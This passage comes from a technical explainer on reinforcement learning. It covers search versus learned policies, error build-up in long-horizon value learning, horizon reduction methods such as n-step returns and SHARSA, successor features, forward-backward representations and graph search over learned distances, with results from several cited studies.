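With 32 steps, the search mostly covered the immediate result of each stop, which gave no measurable benefit. Performance improved once the search reached what the vehicle could do next, but the gain levelled off almost immediately. Even with 2,048 steps, the search looked only about two decisions ahead on average.

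Search raised survival by about 1.4 percentage points, or 3.5 sensors. Without search the vehicle also drove 23% further. The learned policy contributed much more, since survival fell by 8.8 points when Tao and Wang replaced its suggestions with random ones. A search of 2,048 steps took 41.8 seconds on one processor core, thousands of times longer than a direct policy, and a search of 128 steps would take about 2.6 seconds. The vehicle made a decision only every 403 seconds on average, so there is little reason to do more training just to save that time.

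A better-trained policy might not need the search. Tao and Wang trained their policy on a few thousand decisions, first by imitating a planner and then through one round of expert iteration. That round brought the policy's choices closer to the search's but made no measurable difference to survival.

### Training with no search at all

Plain Q-learning does not search in training or at play time. After the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, receives reward $r$ and arrives in $s'$, it makes one update:

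$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\bigl[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\bigr]$$

The step size $\alpha$ sets how far the old estimate moves. The update compares the stored values of single actions in $s'$, but it does not predict where those actions lead or compare sequences of actions.

An agent can still find the best way to act by replaying past experience. Suppose an agent in the six-cell corridor of the earlier section happens to walk straight to the reward and saves its six steps in a replay buffer, a store of past experience. If $\alpha = 1$ and all values start at zero, replaying the steps from last to first gives stepping right the same values that six sweeps of value iteration produced. The greedy agent then goes right from every cell.

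Oren, Vadocz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement*, explain in what sense this is optimization. They define a policy improvement operator as a procedure that turns any non-optimal policy into one that is at least as good in every state and better in some. Tree search and the greedy step in Q-learning can both serve as such operators. If the action values are exact for the current policy, switching to the highest-valued action in every state improves that policy, and repeating this leads to an optimal policy in a finite task.

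Oren and colleagues also treat a replay buffer as an implicit model of the world, because it records where actions led. Training to convergence on a buffer that held every possible transition would solve the whole task, as exhaustive planning would. With a smaller buffer, the agent can at best solve the part of the task its experience covers, and must rely on its value estimates beyond that. Q-learning therefore optimizes over long futures through many small updates, none of which examines a complete plan.

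In a long puzzle that rewards only the solution, random moves may never reach a reward, leaving the agent nothing to learn from. *Learning to Search and Searching to Learn for Generalization in Planning* (Aichmüller, Hesse and Geffner, 2026) uses search to get past this obstacle. During training, the program solves puzzles with a version of A*, a search that always expands the most promising option found so far, wherever it lies in the tree. Learned action values, which estimate the number of steps remaining, guide the search. Q-learning then updates those values from the search's records. The length of any solution the search finds also limits how pessimistic the training targets can be.

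In Blocksworld, where the task is to rearrange stacks of blocks, the program trained on puzzles with fewer than 30 blocks. It then used its learned values to solve puzzles with 488 blocks by greedy choice alone. Blocksworld suits this approach because a simple strategy works at any size: putting the blocks on the table, then building the required stacks from the bottom up. In Floortile, another training domain, the program never learned to solve all of its training puzzles, and its searches stayed long.

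## Experiments on error growth in long-horizon value learning

Q-learning carries information about a distant reward backwards one step at a time, and it carries errors the same way. Each target contains the current estimate for the next state. If that estimate is 5 points too high, training pushes the present state's estimate almost 5 points too high, and the error then passes to the state before it. The network also fits each target imperfectly, which adds new errors along the way. These errors barely fade when the discount is close to 1, so an estimate far from the reward can contain errors from every state in between.

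The maximum of several value estimates tends to be too high, even when each estimate is right on average. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and each estimate is independently 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low with equal probability. The maximum is then 0.1 in three cases out of four, so it averages 0.05. With ten actions it averages almost 0.1. Q-learning uses this maximum in every target, so errors that might have cancelled add up instead. The problem is worse in offline learning, where the agent has only a fixed set of recordings. If the network overrates an action that is not in the recordings, the target uses that estimate, and the agent cannot correct it by trying the action.

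Function approximation can make an error grow without limit. In an example from Sutton and Barto's textbook, a single parameter $w$ sets the values of two states to $w$ and $2w$, and moving from the first to the second gives no reward. With $w = 10$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the first state's estimate is 10 and its target is 19.8. Training raises $w$ to close the gap, but this also raises the second state's estimate, so the target rises about twice as fast as the first state's estimate. With a step size of 0.1, each update multiplies $w$ by 1.098, and after 100 updates it is over 10,000 times its starting value.

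This happens only if training keeps using the first move and neglects what follows it. If the task ends after the second state with no reward, an update there lowers $w$ by 40%, which more than cancels the rise. An agent that learns from its own behaviour makes both updates equally often, but off-policy data, which come from another way of acting, can produce one update far more often than the other. Sutton and Barto call the combination of bootstrapping, function approximation and off-policy data the "deadly triad", because values can then grow without limit. Removing any one of the three can avoid this danger. Values can diverge even without maximization, since the example offers no choice of actions.

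### The combination lock

Errors can also ruin a policy without growing forever. Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, measured this in the combination lock, a task whose correct values are known. It is a row of states with two actions in each. The right action moves the agent one state forward, and the wrong one sends it back to the start. The agent loses a point on every step until it reaches the end, and rewards are not discounted, so a state's correct value is minus the number of steps left. The right action varies randomly from state to state, so the network has to memorize it for each one.

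Park and colleagues trained two deep Q-networks on locks of 256 to 4,096 states. One used ordinary one-step targets. The other used 64-step returns, which add up the next 64 recorded rewards and only then an estimate:

$$R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \cdots + \gamma^{n-1}R_{t+n} + \gamma^n \max_a Q(S_{t+n}, a)$$

In the longest lock, information about the goal passes through about 4,000 one-step targets to reach the start, but only 64 multi-step targets.

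As the locks grew, the one-step learner's success rate fell faster. Both learners matched their own targets about equally well, but the one-step learner's values were much further from the truth, and its errors grew with distance from the goal. A low training error is therefore poor evidence that the values are right, because small misses can add up. If every one-step estimate misses its target by 0.1 in the same direction, the training error looks small everywhere, but the value of a state 4,000 steps from the goal is off by 400 points. With 64-step targets, it would be off by about 6.

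Larger networks, lower learning rates and slower updates of the target estimates helped the one-step learner little or not at all. The 64-step learner did much better with a network of the default size.

### A billion recorded steps

Park and colleagues then used four simulated robot tasks. In one, a robot arm must rearrange eight cubes. In two others, the arm must solve Lights Out puzzles with 20 and 24 buttons, where pressing a button also switches its neighbours. In the fourth, a humanoid with 21 controllable joints must walk through a giant maze. The agents learned offline from up to a billion recorded steps, about 1,000 times the usual amount. Scripted controllers had generated these steps by moving random cubes, pressing random buttons or walking to random places. Each task had five test goals, and the value functions took the goal as an input.

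To isolate decision-making, Park and colleagues gave the agents exact positions instead of camera images and removed goals that might require generalizing beyond the data. The standard methods still levelled off far below full success. Two of them, SAC+BC and IQL, use one-step bootstrapping. SAC+BC trains a policy network towards high-valued actions while keeping it close to the recorded ones, and IQL learns its values without evaluating unrecorded actions. With a billion steps, both scored zero on the cubes and under 20% on the puzzles. IQL scored 19% on the 20-button puzzle because it solved one of the five goals almost every time and never solved the others.

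SAC+BC networks with up to 591 million parameters, 35 times the size of the originals, did somewhat better on some tasks but still failed completely on the cube tasks. Training one took eight days, so Park and colleagues could not test whether a still larger network with a lower learning rate would succeed. They also tried transformers, more expressive policies, extra value networks and different training settings. Training five times as long helped in the maze but not much elsewhere.

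The same methods generally improved with more data when there were only two cubes or 16 buttons, which suggests that the recordings were good enough. This doesn't prove that length was the obstacle on the harder versions, because going from 16 buttons to 20 lengthens the task only a little but multiplies the number of light patterns by 16.

### Shortening the horizon

Changing only the length of the targets is a better test. Park and colleagues trained SAC+BC with 25-step returns on the puzzles and 50-step returns on the other tasks, keeping the network size and the rest of the training objective the same. This shortens the value horizon, the number of value estimates between an action and the goal.

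Hierarchical policies shorten the policy horizon instead. A high-level policy picks a subgoal 25 or 50 steps ahead, and a low-level policy picks actions to reach it. Hierarchical imitation trains both levels to imitate the recordings and uses no values. HIQL uses a value function, trained with one-step targets, to decide which recorded subgoals and actions to favour.

SHARSA, Park and colleagues' own method, shortens both. It chooses an action in three steps:

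1. A high-level policy, trained by imitation, proposes 32 subgoals.
2. A value function trained on 25- or 50-step returns scores them, and the agent takes the highest.
3. A low-level policy, also trained by imitation, chooses an action towards that subgoal.

The value function estimates how well the recorded behaviour would do after each subgoal. Its targets don't include a maximum, so they avoid the upward bias. Double SHARSA also proposes 32 low-level actions and picks among them by value. Both methods act greedily on learned values, because they compare subgoals without predicting what would happen after them.

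These are the success rates after training on 100 million steps:

| Method | Horizon shortened | Eight cubes | 20 buttons | 24 buttons | Maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | none | 0% | 0% | 0% | 6% |
| IQL | none | 0% | 20% | 13% | 17% |
| SAC+BC | none | 0% | 19% | 14% | 36% |
| SAC+BC with n-step returns | value | 0% | 71% | 21% | 91% |
| Hierarchical imitation | policy | 26% | 6% | 4% | 27% |
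| HIQL | policy | 8% | 9% | 9% | 76% |
| SHARSA | both | 36% | 96% | 64% | 53% |
| Double SHARSA | both | 22% | 94% | 72% | 68% |

Longer returns helped most on the 20-button puzzle and in the maze, but didn't help with the cubes, where only the methods with a hierarchical policy ever succeeded. SHARSA adds a value function to hierarchical imitation, and comparing their two rows shows that the values contribute 90 points on the 20-button puzzle, 60 on the other puzzle, 26 in the maze and 10 on the cubes.

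No method mastered all four tasks. With a billion steps, SHARSA rose to 71% on the 24-button puzzle but fell to 21% on the cubes, below hierarchical imitation at 27%. Every method failed on the same one of the five goals in the 24-button puzzle at every data size. Park and colleagues say that a two-level hierarchy reduces the build-up of errors but does not remove its cause.

### Good values, hard policy

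The cube results bear on a separate claim by Park and colleagues, that a perfect value function would not guarantee a good policy. A robot's actions are continuous, so it cannot compare the values of all of them, and these methods train a policy network to output a good action directly. For a distant goal, the right action can depend on the layout of the whole maze, and the network may be unable to fit such a complicated rule. For a nearby subgoal, the right action depends only on the next stretch. An agent with a few discrete actions doesn't need a policy network, because it can compare the values of its actions and pick the best one.

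Park and colleagues ran no separate experiment with perfect values and relied partly on earlier work. Their best evidence is that making the policy hierarchical raised the success rate of imitation learning on the cube tasks from 0% to 26%. Neither version uses a value function, so value errors cannot explain the difference.

### What a shorter horizon can lose

Nidadala and Guthi (2026), in *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, argue that training on short segments can discard information the agent needs to identify the best policy, however much data it has. In their first example, the agent chooses left or right, walks along a corridor, and gets a reward at the end only if it chose left. If every training segment starts after the choice and stops before the reward, the two choices look identical.

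In another example, a greedy action earns 1 point per step but leads to a large penalty at the end. Over an 11-step window, always taking it earns 11 points, while a patient policy earns nothing. If the later penalty is 100, the greedy policy loses 89 points overall. A third example has two corridors that look the same to the network until after the segment ends. Nidadala and Guthi conclude that shortening is safe only if policies with different total rewards also produce different segments, a condition they call H-sufficiency.

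The proofs are correct for these learners, but they do not apply directly to n-step returns or SHARSA. Those methods add a value estimate for everything after the segment, so the penalty of 100 can still affect the values of earlier choices through later updates. Their segments can also start at any recorded state, including the one where the agent chooses left or right. The third example also applies to these methods, because no value function can give different values to states that look identical in its input.

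Park and colleagues acknowledge that n-step returns have a different weakness. These returns depend on the recorded behaviour within each segment being nearly optimal. If a recorded robot makes a good move and then wanders for 24 steps, a 25-step target counts the wandering against the good move. A one-step target would use only the value of the state the move led to.

The combination lock contains this distortion too. Each run in its 64-step data consists of either 64 right actions or 64 wrong ones. The first wrong action returns the agent to the start and the next 63 keep it there, so the target counts 64 lost steps for a mistake that would make a good agent lose only one. The distortion is harmless here and may even have helped, because it widens the action gap at the start from 1 point to 64. The 64-step learner's higher success rate may therefore be partly due to the data. Its smaller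 value errors are stronger evidence, because Park and colleagues measured them against the true number of steps left.

### Searching for better targets

If a model of the task is available, training can search for the best path through each segment and need not rely on recorded behaviour. Hadar, Agostinelli and Shperberg (2025) did this in *Beyond Single-Step Updates* for Rubik's Cube, a 35-tile sliding puzzle, and 7×7 Lights Out. Their network estimates the number of moves left, which is a value function with the sign reversed.

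During training, a small search starts from a random state and stops after expanding 10, 50 or 100 states. Each expanded state gets a new target, which is the length of the best path to the edge of the search plus the network's estimate there. In a second version, the search only selects the training states, and the targets are still computed with one-step lookahead. Comparing the two versions separates the benefit of multi-step targets from the benefit of training on states that a search encounters.

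Both versions generally did better than ordinary one-step training. On Lights Out, the one-step network solved only 5% to 13% of the test puzzles, depending on how many states the solver processed at a time. On Rubik's Cube, it solved 69% when the solver processed one state at a time, and it needed about 100 times as many states as the networks that used search only to select their training states. Those networks also beat the ones with longer targets on Rubik's Cube, but longer targets usually improved results further on the other two puzzles.

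The one-step network's worst errors came in states that looked almost solved. In one sliding puzzle with nearly every tile in place, it estimated that 3.1 moves remained, while the networks trained with search estimated between 14.6 and 16.3. Random sampling seldom produces such states, but a solver favors them because their estimates are low. Part of the problem with one-step training is therefore poor coverage, which longer targets alone would not fix. Hadar and colleagues tested all of these networks by using them to guide a search, so the results do not show how well greedy choice would have worked.

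### Learning values without one-step bootstrapping

An agent can avoid bootstrapping by learning from complete recordings. If a recorded robot reached a goal 300 steps after some action, the Monte Carlo target for that action is $\gamma^{300}$, which contains no estimate, so errors cannot pass from one target to the next. However, the recorded outcomes vary a lot, and the values reflect how the recorded robot behaved, including any detours.

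Contrastive learning does something similar by classification. The network receives a state, an action and a goal, and learns to distinguish goals that the robot reached later in the same recording from goals drawn at random. Its score approaches the logarithm of the Monte Carlo value plus a term that depends only on the goal and so doesn't affect which action scores highest. In Park and colleagues' study, the contrastive method CRL reached 76% in the maze with 100 million steps, against 17% and 36% for the two one-step methods. It did no better than them on the puzzles and scored zero on the cubes, so removing bootstrapping was not enough on those tasks.

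Park, Oberai and colleagues (2025), in *Transitive RL*, keep bootstrapping but reduce the number of rounds. If a goal is worth 1 on arrival and $d$ steps away, its value is $\gamma^d$. A route through a subgoal $w$ has the product of two such values, so training can join two short routes into a longer one:

$$V(s,g) \leftarrow \max_w V(s,w)\,V(w,g)$$

Values for one step give values for two, then four, then eight. At best, 12 rounds cover 4,096 steps.

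How much this helps depends on the kind of error each update adds. Suppose every update overestimates the distance by 1%. For a goal 64 steps away, six rounds of doubling give an estimate of 68 steps, while 63 one-step updates give about 90. But if every update adds a tenth of a step regardless of distance, both methods end up 6.3 steps too high, because each joined target in the doubling method contains the errors of both halves. Transitive RL gives short routes extra weight in training to keep those halves accurate.

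The maximum over subgoals is dangerous for the usual reason: it picks whichever subgoal the network overrates. Transitive RL considers only states that lie between the start and the goal in the same recording, and replaces the maximum with a softer average that favours high values. Two earlier methods without these restrictions scored at most 2% on the tasks below. Park, Oberai and colleagues trained on the billion-step recordings and changed only the value targets, apart from tuning how closely each policy followed the data:

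| Value target | Maze | 20 buttons | 24 buttons |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step bootstrapping | 3% | 19% | 13% |
| Monte Carlo | 79% | 47% | 37% |
| Transitive RL | 79% | 97% | 51% |

Transitive RL also matched the best $n$-step method on each task without tuning $n$. Park, Oberai and colleagues left out the cube tasks because no method without a hierarchical policy had made real progress on them.

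The joining rule assumes that actions have predictable results. *GTRL* (Chowdhury, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) gives a counterexample in which a teleporter sends the agent to one of two places with equal probability. The goal is one step from the first place and ten from the second. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the true value before teleporting is 0.938, but joining recorded steps gives 0.980, as if the agent could choose the lucky outcome. More data does not correct this overestimate. The method also gives no target for a state and a goal that never appear in the same recording.

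GTRL fixes both faults by restoring a one-step target, which averages over random outcomes and needs no subgoal. Where both kinds of target exist, training uses the larger. GTRL also gives less weight to lucky outcomes in the recordings. It averaged 73% across ten standard tasks, against 55% for Transitive RL, and 35% against 10% on five tasks that require joining short recordings. The gap was smaller in four mazes with random teleporters, at 42% against 32.5%. But values still have to propagate one step at a time between states and goals that no recording connects. One-step learning also isn't always the weaker method, since Chowdhury and colleagues report that ordinary IQL beat GTRL at moving two cubes, 64% to 37%.

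### A limit of values or of training?

For the button puzzles and the maze, the evidence suggests that performance was limited by the training method rather than by network size. Changing the training targets while keeping the network the same size raised SAC+BC from 19% to 71% on the 20-button puzzle and from 36% to 91% in the maze. A network too small to hold useful values could not have improved like that. The ChessBench network's success with Stockfish's labels also supports this explanation.

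On the cube tasks, changing only the value targets never helped, while hierarchical imitation, which uses no values, succeeded about a quarter of the time. This suggests a problem in the policy, but that problem could be hiding another in the values, which nobody can check because the correct values are unknown. These robot experiments also did not add decision-time search to the agents that failed, so they do not show whether looking ahead would have helped. They do show that, on some long tasks, better value targets or a choice among subgoals can recover much of the lost performance without search.

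## Tests with new goals: successor features and goal-conditioned values

An ordinary value function is learned for one reward, so its values are wrong once the goal changes. The two main ways to cover many goals are to store predictions from which the agent can compute values for each new reward, and to give the value function the goal as an input.

### Successor features

In *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016) separate what an agent will encounter from how much each encounter is worth. They write the reward for a step as a weighted sum:

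$$r(s,a,s') = \phi(s,a,s') \cdot w$$

Here $\phi$ lists features of the step, such as the apples and berries collected, and $w$ lists the points for each. The successor features $\psi^\pi(s,a)$ are the discounted totals of these features that the agent expects if it takes action $a$ and then follows policy $\pi$. The weights are the same at every step, so they come out of the sum:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \psi^\pi(s,a) \cdot w$$

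A new $w$ therefore gives new action values at once. Successor features satisfy a Bellman equation in which features replace rewards, so an agent can learn them with the usual methods. They generalize Peter Dayan's 1993 successor representation, which researchers have also looked for in people.

In the first section's grid, the cell below B was worth 17.8, all of it from repeated visits to A. At 10 points per visit, this is a discounted total of 1.78 visits. If A's prize drops to 4 points, successor features correctly re-evaluate the same policy at 1.78 × 4 = 7.1. But they do not find a better policy, such as returning repeatedly to B, which would earn 16.6.

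### Choosing among stored policies

Generalized policy improvement (GPI) gets more out of old policies by combining several. The agent stores successor features for policies $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_n$, evaluates all of them on the new weights, and takes the action with the highest value under any of them:

$$\pi(s) \in \arg\max_a \max_i \psi^{\pi_i}(s,a) \cdot w$$

It makes a new choice at every step, so it can start with one policy and switch to another. Barreto and colleagues prove that with exact values the resulting policy is at least as good as every stored policy, and it can be better than all of them. If the action values are wrong by up to $\varepsilon$, the guarantee weakens by at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, the same bound as for greedy choice on a single value function.

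A second theorem compares GPI with the best possible policy for the new task. Suppose two reward functions never differ by more than $d$ on any step. A policy's total under one then differs from its total under the other by at most $d/(1-\gamma)$. The best policy for the old reward can lose at most twice that on the new one, because it may earn less than before while a rival earns more. Barreto, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement*, set out the argument in terms of this largest difference. For weighted features, $d$ is at most the distance between the two weight vectors times $\phi_{\max}$, the length of the longest feature vector. The loss of GPI is therefore at most

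$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\Bigl(\phi_{\max} \min_j \lVert w - w_j \rVert + \varepsilon\Bigr)$$

where $w_j$ are the weights for which the agent has stored optimal policies. An agent that has solved a similar task should do well on the new one.

GPI can still miss an easy solution. Suppose an agent, with no discounting, can go right and get 3 apples, or go left and then choose between two bundles of fruit. It has stored one policy for collecting apples and one for collecting berries, and both go left and take the first bundle.

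| Route | Apples | Berries | Total for weights (1, 1) | Total for weights (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, first bundle | 10 | 9 | 19 | 1 |
| Left, second bundle | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Right | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

With weights of (1, 1), GPI goes left and earns 19, the best total. With weights of (1, −1), where each berry subtracts a point, it goes right and earns 3, although it could have earned 8. Both stored policies take the first bundle after going left, so GPI assigns left a value of 1. If the agent started at the second choice, it would correctly pick the second bundle. It never gets there, because its value for left assumes it will follow one of the stored policies from then on.

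The agent could solve the problem with one more step of lookahead, which would let it compare the bundles before choosing a direction, or with a third stored policy that takes the second bundle. The performance bound does not help predict this failure. It requires a discount below 1, and at $\gamma = 0.9$ it would allow a loss of 269, when the actual loss is about 4.

In longer tasks, the agent cannot store every useful combination, because a sequence of 20 two-way choices has over a million possible routes. *Constructing a Good Behavior Basis for Transfer using Generalized Policy Updates* (2021) and *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features as a Basis for Optimal Policy Transfer* (2022) study which policies to keep. Barreto and colleagues suggest adding a policy only when its weights are far from the weights of every policy already stored.

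One test of the method used a simulated building with four rooms, where an agent collected objects of three kinds on its way to a goal. The points for each kind changed every 20,000 steps, creating 250 tasks in all. The method's average return was more than twice that of an earlier method for reusing policies, whose return was about twice that of plain Q-learning. In another experiment, a simulated arm trained to reach 4 targets also improved at reaching 8 others. However, the designers had given it the distances to all 12 targets as features, so it already had the features it needed for the new tasks.

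### Forward-backward representations

Forward-backward representations remove the need to choose features and policies by hand. For each state and action, a table could list the discounted number of visits the agent will make to every state under some policy. Multiplying each count by the reward in that state and adding up the results would give the action value for any reward. This table would be far too large, so two networks learn to approximate it. The forward network $F(s,a,z)$ and the backward network $B(s')$ each output a list of $d$ numbers. Their dot product estimates how often the agent will visit $s'$ relative to how often $s'$ appears in the training data.

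The list $z$, also $d$ numbers long, describes a task. Training covers many different $z$ and teaches a policy $\pi_z$ to pick the action with the highest $F(s,a,z) \cdot z$. To handle a new reward, the agent does the following:

1. It computes the reward in a sample of stored states.
2. It multiplies $B(s)$ by the reward in each state and averages the results to get $z$.
3. It acts with $\pi_z$, with no further training or search.

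To reach a state $g$, the agent uses $z = B(g)$. In the fruit example, training could have covered the weights (1, −1), and the agent would then have learned the missing route. The method gives an optimal policy for every reward if each list has enough numbers and the data come from every part of the environment. With fewer numbers, it keeps only a rough summary of where each policy leads.

In *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*, Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025) used this method to control a simulated human body. Their model, Meta Motivo, learned in the simulator and from 29 hours of recorded human movement, and the recordings kept its policies close to natural behaviour. They tested it on 45 reward functions and 50 poses without training it for any of them. They compared it with agents trained separately for each task using TD3, a standard method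 that learns action values and a policy, and with a planner that searched using the exact simulator.

| Method | Average reward | Poses reached |
|---|---|---|
| TD3, trained separately for each task | 249.7 | 98% |
| Planner with the exact simulator | 178.5 | 73% |
| Meta Motivo, 25 million parameters | 151.7 | 48% |
| Meta Motivo, 288 million parameters | 179.9 | 66% |

The planner needed at least 30 minutes to produce 10 seconds of movement. The smaller Meta Motivo needed 12 seconds, mostly to compute $z$. On the reward tasks, the larger network earned as much reward as the planner. Planners that used a learned model instead of the simulator did badly. TD3, which was trained for the specific task, did best, beating both the planner with this amount of search and the network trained in advance for general use.

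Meta Motivo also reproduced 83% of unseen recorded movements. It did poorly on movements unlike those in its training recordings, such as movements close to the ground. It senses only its own body, so it cannot find its way around obstacles or handle objects. Tirinzoni and colleagues suggest that such tasks might require planning at play time or quick further learning.

Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *BFM-Zero*, put a similar model on a real humanoid robot, the Unitree G1. The same policy can follow a recorded motion, move to a pose or maximize a reward, depending on the $z$ it receives. Its average error was about a third higher for poses from an unfamiliar collection of movements than for poses from the training collection. When the first $z$ doesn't work well enough, the system searches over task descriptions instead of individual movements, trying variations of $z$ in a simulator without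 changing the network.

### Learning from goals reached by accident

A universal value function takes the goal as an input, so one network estimates $V(s,g)$ for every pair of state and goal. Barreto and colleagues point out that GPI's highest stored value is also such a function, with $w$ as the goal. A network trained directly on goals does not need weighted features or a list of stored policies, but it has to generalize to goals it has not seen, and GPI's guarantee does not apply to it.

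A distant goal may never produce a reward if the agent never reaches it. Hindsight relabelling gets around this by changing the goal after the fact. Suppose a robot sets out for the kitchen and ends up in the hall. The recording teaches it little about reaching the kitchen, but it shows one way to reach the hall. Training therefore replaces the original goal with a state that the robot visited later, and gives a reward of −1 for every step before it got there. If that state is $k$ steps away along the recording, the value settles at

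$$V(s,g) = -\frac{1-\gamma^k}{1-\gamma}$$

Training also uses random goals from other recordings, so that values can spread along routes that no single recording contains. In *Test-Time Graph Search for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Opryshko, Quan and colleagues (2025) describe a typical mixture in which 50% of goals are later states from the same recording, 30% are random states and 20% are the current state.

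These values are much better for nearby goals than for distant ones. One reason is the build-up of errors covered in the previous section. *Value-Guided Action Planning with JEPA World Models* (Destrade, Bounou and colleagues, 2026) gives two others: training samples only a small share of the possible pairs of distant states, and the values hardly change from one distant state to the next, for the same reason that action gaps shrink with distance.

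Such values can still guide a search. Destrade and colleagues trained a network to represent images so that the distance between two representations matched the number of steps between the states. A planner then used a learned model to look for actions that would bring its predicted state close to the goal. In mazes with unfamiliar layouts, it succeeded 63% of the time, compared with 54% when it used a representation trained only for prediction.

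### Graph search over learned distances

If learned values are reliable only over short distances, a search can join short trips into long ones. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2019) tested this in *Search on the Replay Buffer*. Their method, SoRB, works like this:

1. Training with a reward of −1 per step, and no discount, gives values that estimate the number of steps between any two states.
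2. States from the replay buffer become points on a graph, and SoRB links the pairs that the values place close together.
3. When the agent receives a goal, a standard shortest-path algorithm finds a route through the graph.
4. The agent heads for the first point on the route, using the same goal-conditioned policy it would have used without search.

The search uses the stored states and the distances between them as a coarse map, so it doesn't need a model that predicts the result of each action.

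Eysenbach and colleagues compared SoRB with four other methods in simulated houses, where the agent saw only images of its surroundings and its goal. As the distance to the goal increased from 2 to 20 steps, the other methods, including one based on hindsight relabelling, failed more often, while SoRB still reached about 90% of goals. In a simpler task without images, SoRB's success rate dropped only slightly for goals over 100 steps away, while the same policy without search reached only nearby goals.

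One wrong distance estimate can ruin a route. If the network estimates that two distant rooms are one step apart, the shortest path will probably go through this "wormhole". Choosing the shortest route favours underestimated distances, just as taking the maximum in Q-learning favours overestimated values. SoRB reduces the problem by combining estimates from several networks, which raised success by 10 to 20% for goals at least 10 steps away.

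Opryshko and colleagues ran a newer test. It is also cleaner, because they added graph search to agents that other researchers had designed and left the trained networks unchanged. Their method samples 4,000 states from the training data and plans one route per episode. It allows long links but penalizes them heavily. With a threshold of 24 steps, a link of 20 steps has a weight of 20, while a link of 48 steps has a weight of 48 million. The search therefore uses a long link only if there is no chain of short ones.

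The hardest tests were giant mazes, where the training data contained only short trips that the agent had to join together. The table gives success rates without and with graph search for a simple moving point, a four-legged robot (the "ant") and a humanoid:

| Agent | Point | Ant | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCIQL (goal-conditioned IQL) | 0% → 98% | 0% → 33% | 0% → 0% |
| HIQL | 0% → 81% | 1% → 79% | 4% → 78% |
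| SAW (one policy trained from a hierarchical one) | 7% → 82% | 0% → 37% | 0% → 80% |
| OTA (values for single steps and for longer stretches) | 43% → 87% | 35% → 71% | 82% → 89% |

HIQL already picks subgoals with a learned policy, so it failed because of how it chose them. Search did not help GCIQL with the humanoid because GCIQL could not reliably reach even nearby goals. Better training can also replace some of the search. OTA reached 82% in the humanoid maze without search, slightly more than HIQL did with it.

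Search took little time here. Building the graph took 35 to 100 seconds, finding a route usually took less than a second, and each action took about 1.5 milliseconds longer. But the results depend on two distance thresholds. In the ant maze, HIQL's success with search ranged from 1% to 79% across five settings. With one fixed setting for all three mazes, it reached 73%, 48% and 69%. GAS, a method that trains a special distance function for its graph, scored 86% in the ant maze and 82% in the humanoid maze when tuned for each. With the settings tuned for the ant maze, it scored only 8% in the humanoid maze.

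Opryshko and colleagues conclude that ordinary value functions already contain enough local information for long plans, but their own comparison suggests that the values may matter less than this implies. When they replaced the learned distances with straight-line distances that ignored the walls, HIQL still reached 83%, 60% and 73% in the three mazes, so much of the gain came from splitting the trip into short stages. Learned distances remain useful when the agent sees only images and has no coordinates.

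Graph search barely helped robot arms. GCIQL's success rose from 12% to 13% on the 20-button puzzle and stayed at 10% on the 24-button puzzle and 4% on a task with three cubes. According to the learned values, few recorded states lay between the start and the goal, so the graph contained no chain of short stages. This partly answers a question left open by Park and colleagues' experiments on similar puzzles. Searching over stored states doesn't help when the necessary states are missing, although a search with a model could generate them.

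### When the world changes

Successor features handle new rewards only while actions keep the same effects. If someone blocks the route to A in the grid, the stored number of visits is wrong whatever the weights are. The weights remain valid, so the agent needs to relearn only the successor features. *A New Representation of Successor Features for Transfer across Dissimilar Environments* (2021) estimates these features from a mixture of old and new observations and gives a bound on the error in the resulting values that holds with high probability.

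Another approach is to train for the changes in advance. Li and colleagues varied the simulated robot's masses, friction and sensor noise during training, and gave the policy a short history of its observations and actions. When they moved the policy to a different simulator, its average reward fell by only 7%, from 222 to 207. Training for this robustness probably lowered the policy's reward. A version with complete information, trained and run with fixed physics, earned 299.

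SoRB can also adapt by collecting a new map. After training in 100 houses, the agent received 1,000 random observations from each of 22 unfamiliar houses and used them as the points of its graph. It reached almost 80% of goals 10 steps away and 40% of goals 20 steps away. Without search, the same policy reached under 20% of goals at 10 steps and almost none at 20. The comparison favours search because the policy alone could not use the new observations, but the ability to use them is also the practical advantage of keeping a map separate from the policy.

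### The world-model theorem

Many agents that use goal-conditioned values count as "model-free" because they have no component that predicts the next state. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must still have learned a world model, which they define as an estimate of the probability of each next state after each action.

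The goals are sequences of subgoals, such as cleaning the kitchen, then cleaning the living room, then returning to the charger. A goal can also let the agent choose between sequences. A goal's depth $n$ is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. The agent has a failure rate of at most $\delta$ if, for every goal up to depth $n$, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. The theorem assumes a deterministic policy and a finite environment with fixed probabilities, in which the agent sees the full state and can get from any state to any other.

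In the proof, an observer recovers the probabilities by offering the agent bets. Suppose a button opens a door with probability 0.3, and the agent must press it ten times, closing the door each time it opens. The observer offers the agent two ways to succeed: the door opens at most $r$ times, or it opens more than $r$ times. The agent's first action must show which it is aiming for. For $r = 2$, a perfect agent bets on "more than 2", which has a 62% chance. For $r = 3$, it switches to "at most 3", which has a 65% chance. The observer concludes from the switch that the probability is close to 3 in 10. By repeating this for every action and outcome, the observer recovers the whole model without looking inside the agent.

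For an agent that sometimes fails, the switch comes at a less exact point. If the true probability is $P$, the error in the estimate is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

With $P = 0.3$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the limit is 0.07 for goals of depth 100 and 0.007 for depth 10,000. Even if an agent had a failure rate of 0.9, its policy would be enough to estimate the probability to within about 0.02 at depth 10,000. By contrast, Richens and colleagues prove that the policy of an agent that only pursues immediate outcomes need not contain any information about the probabilities.

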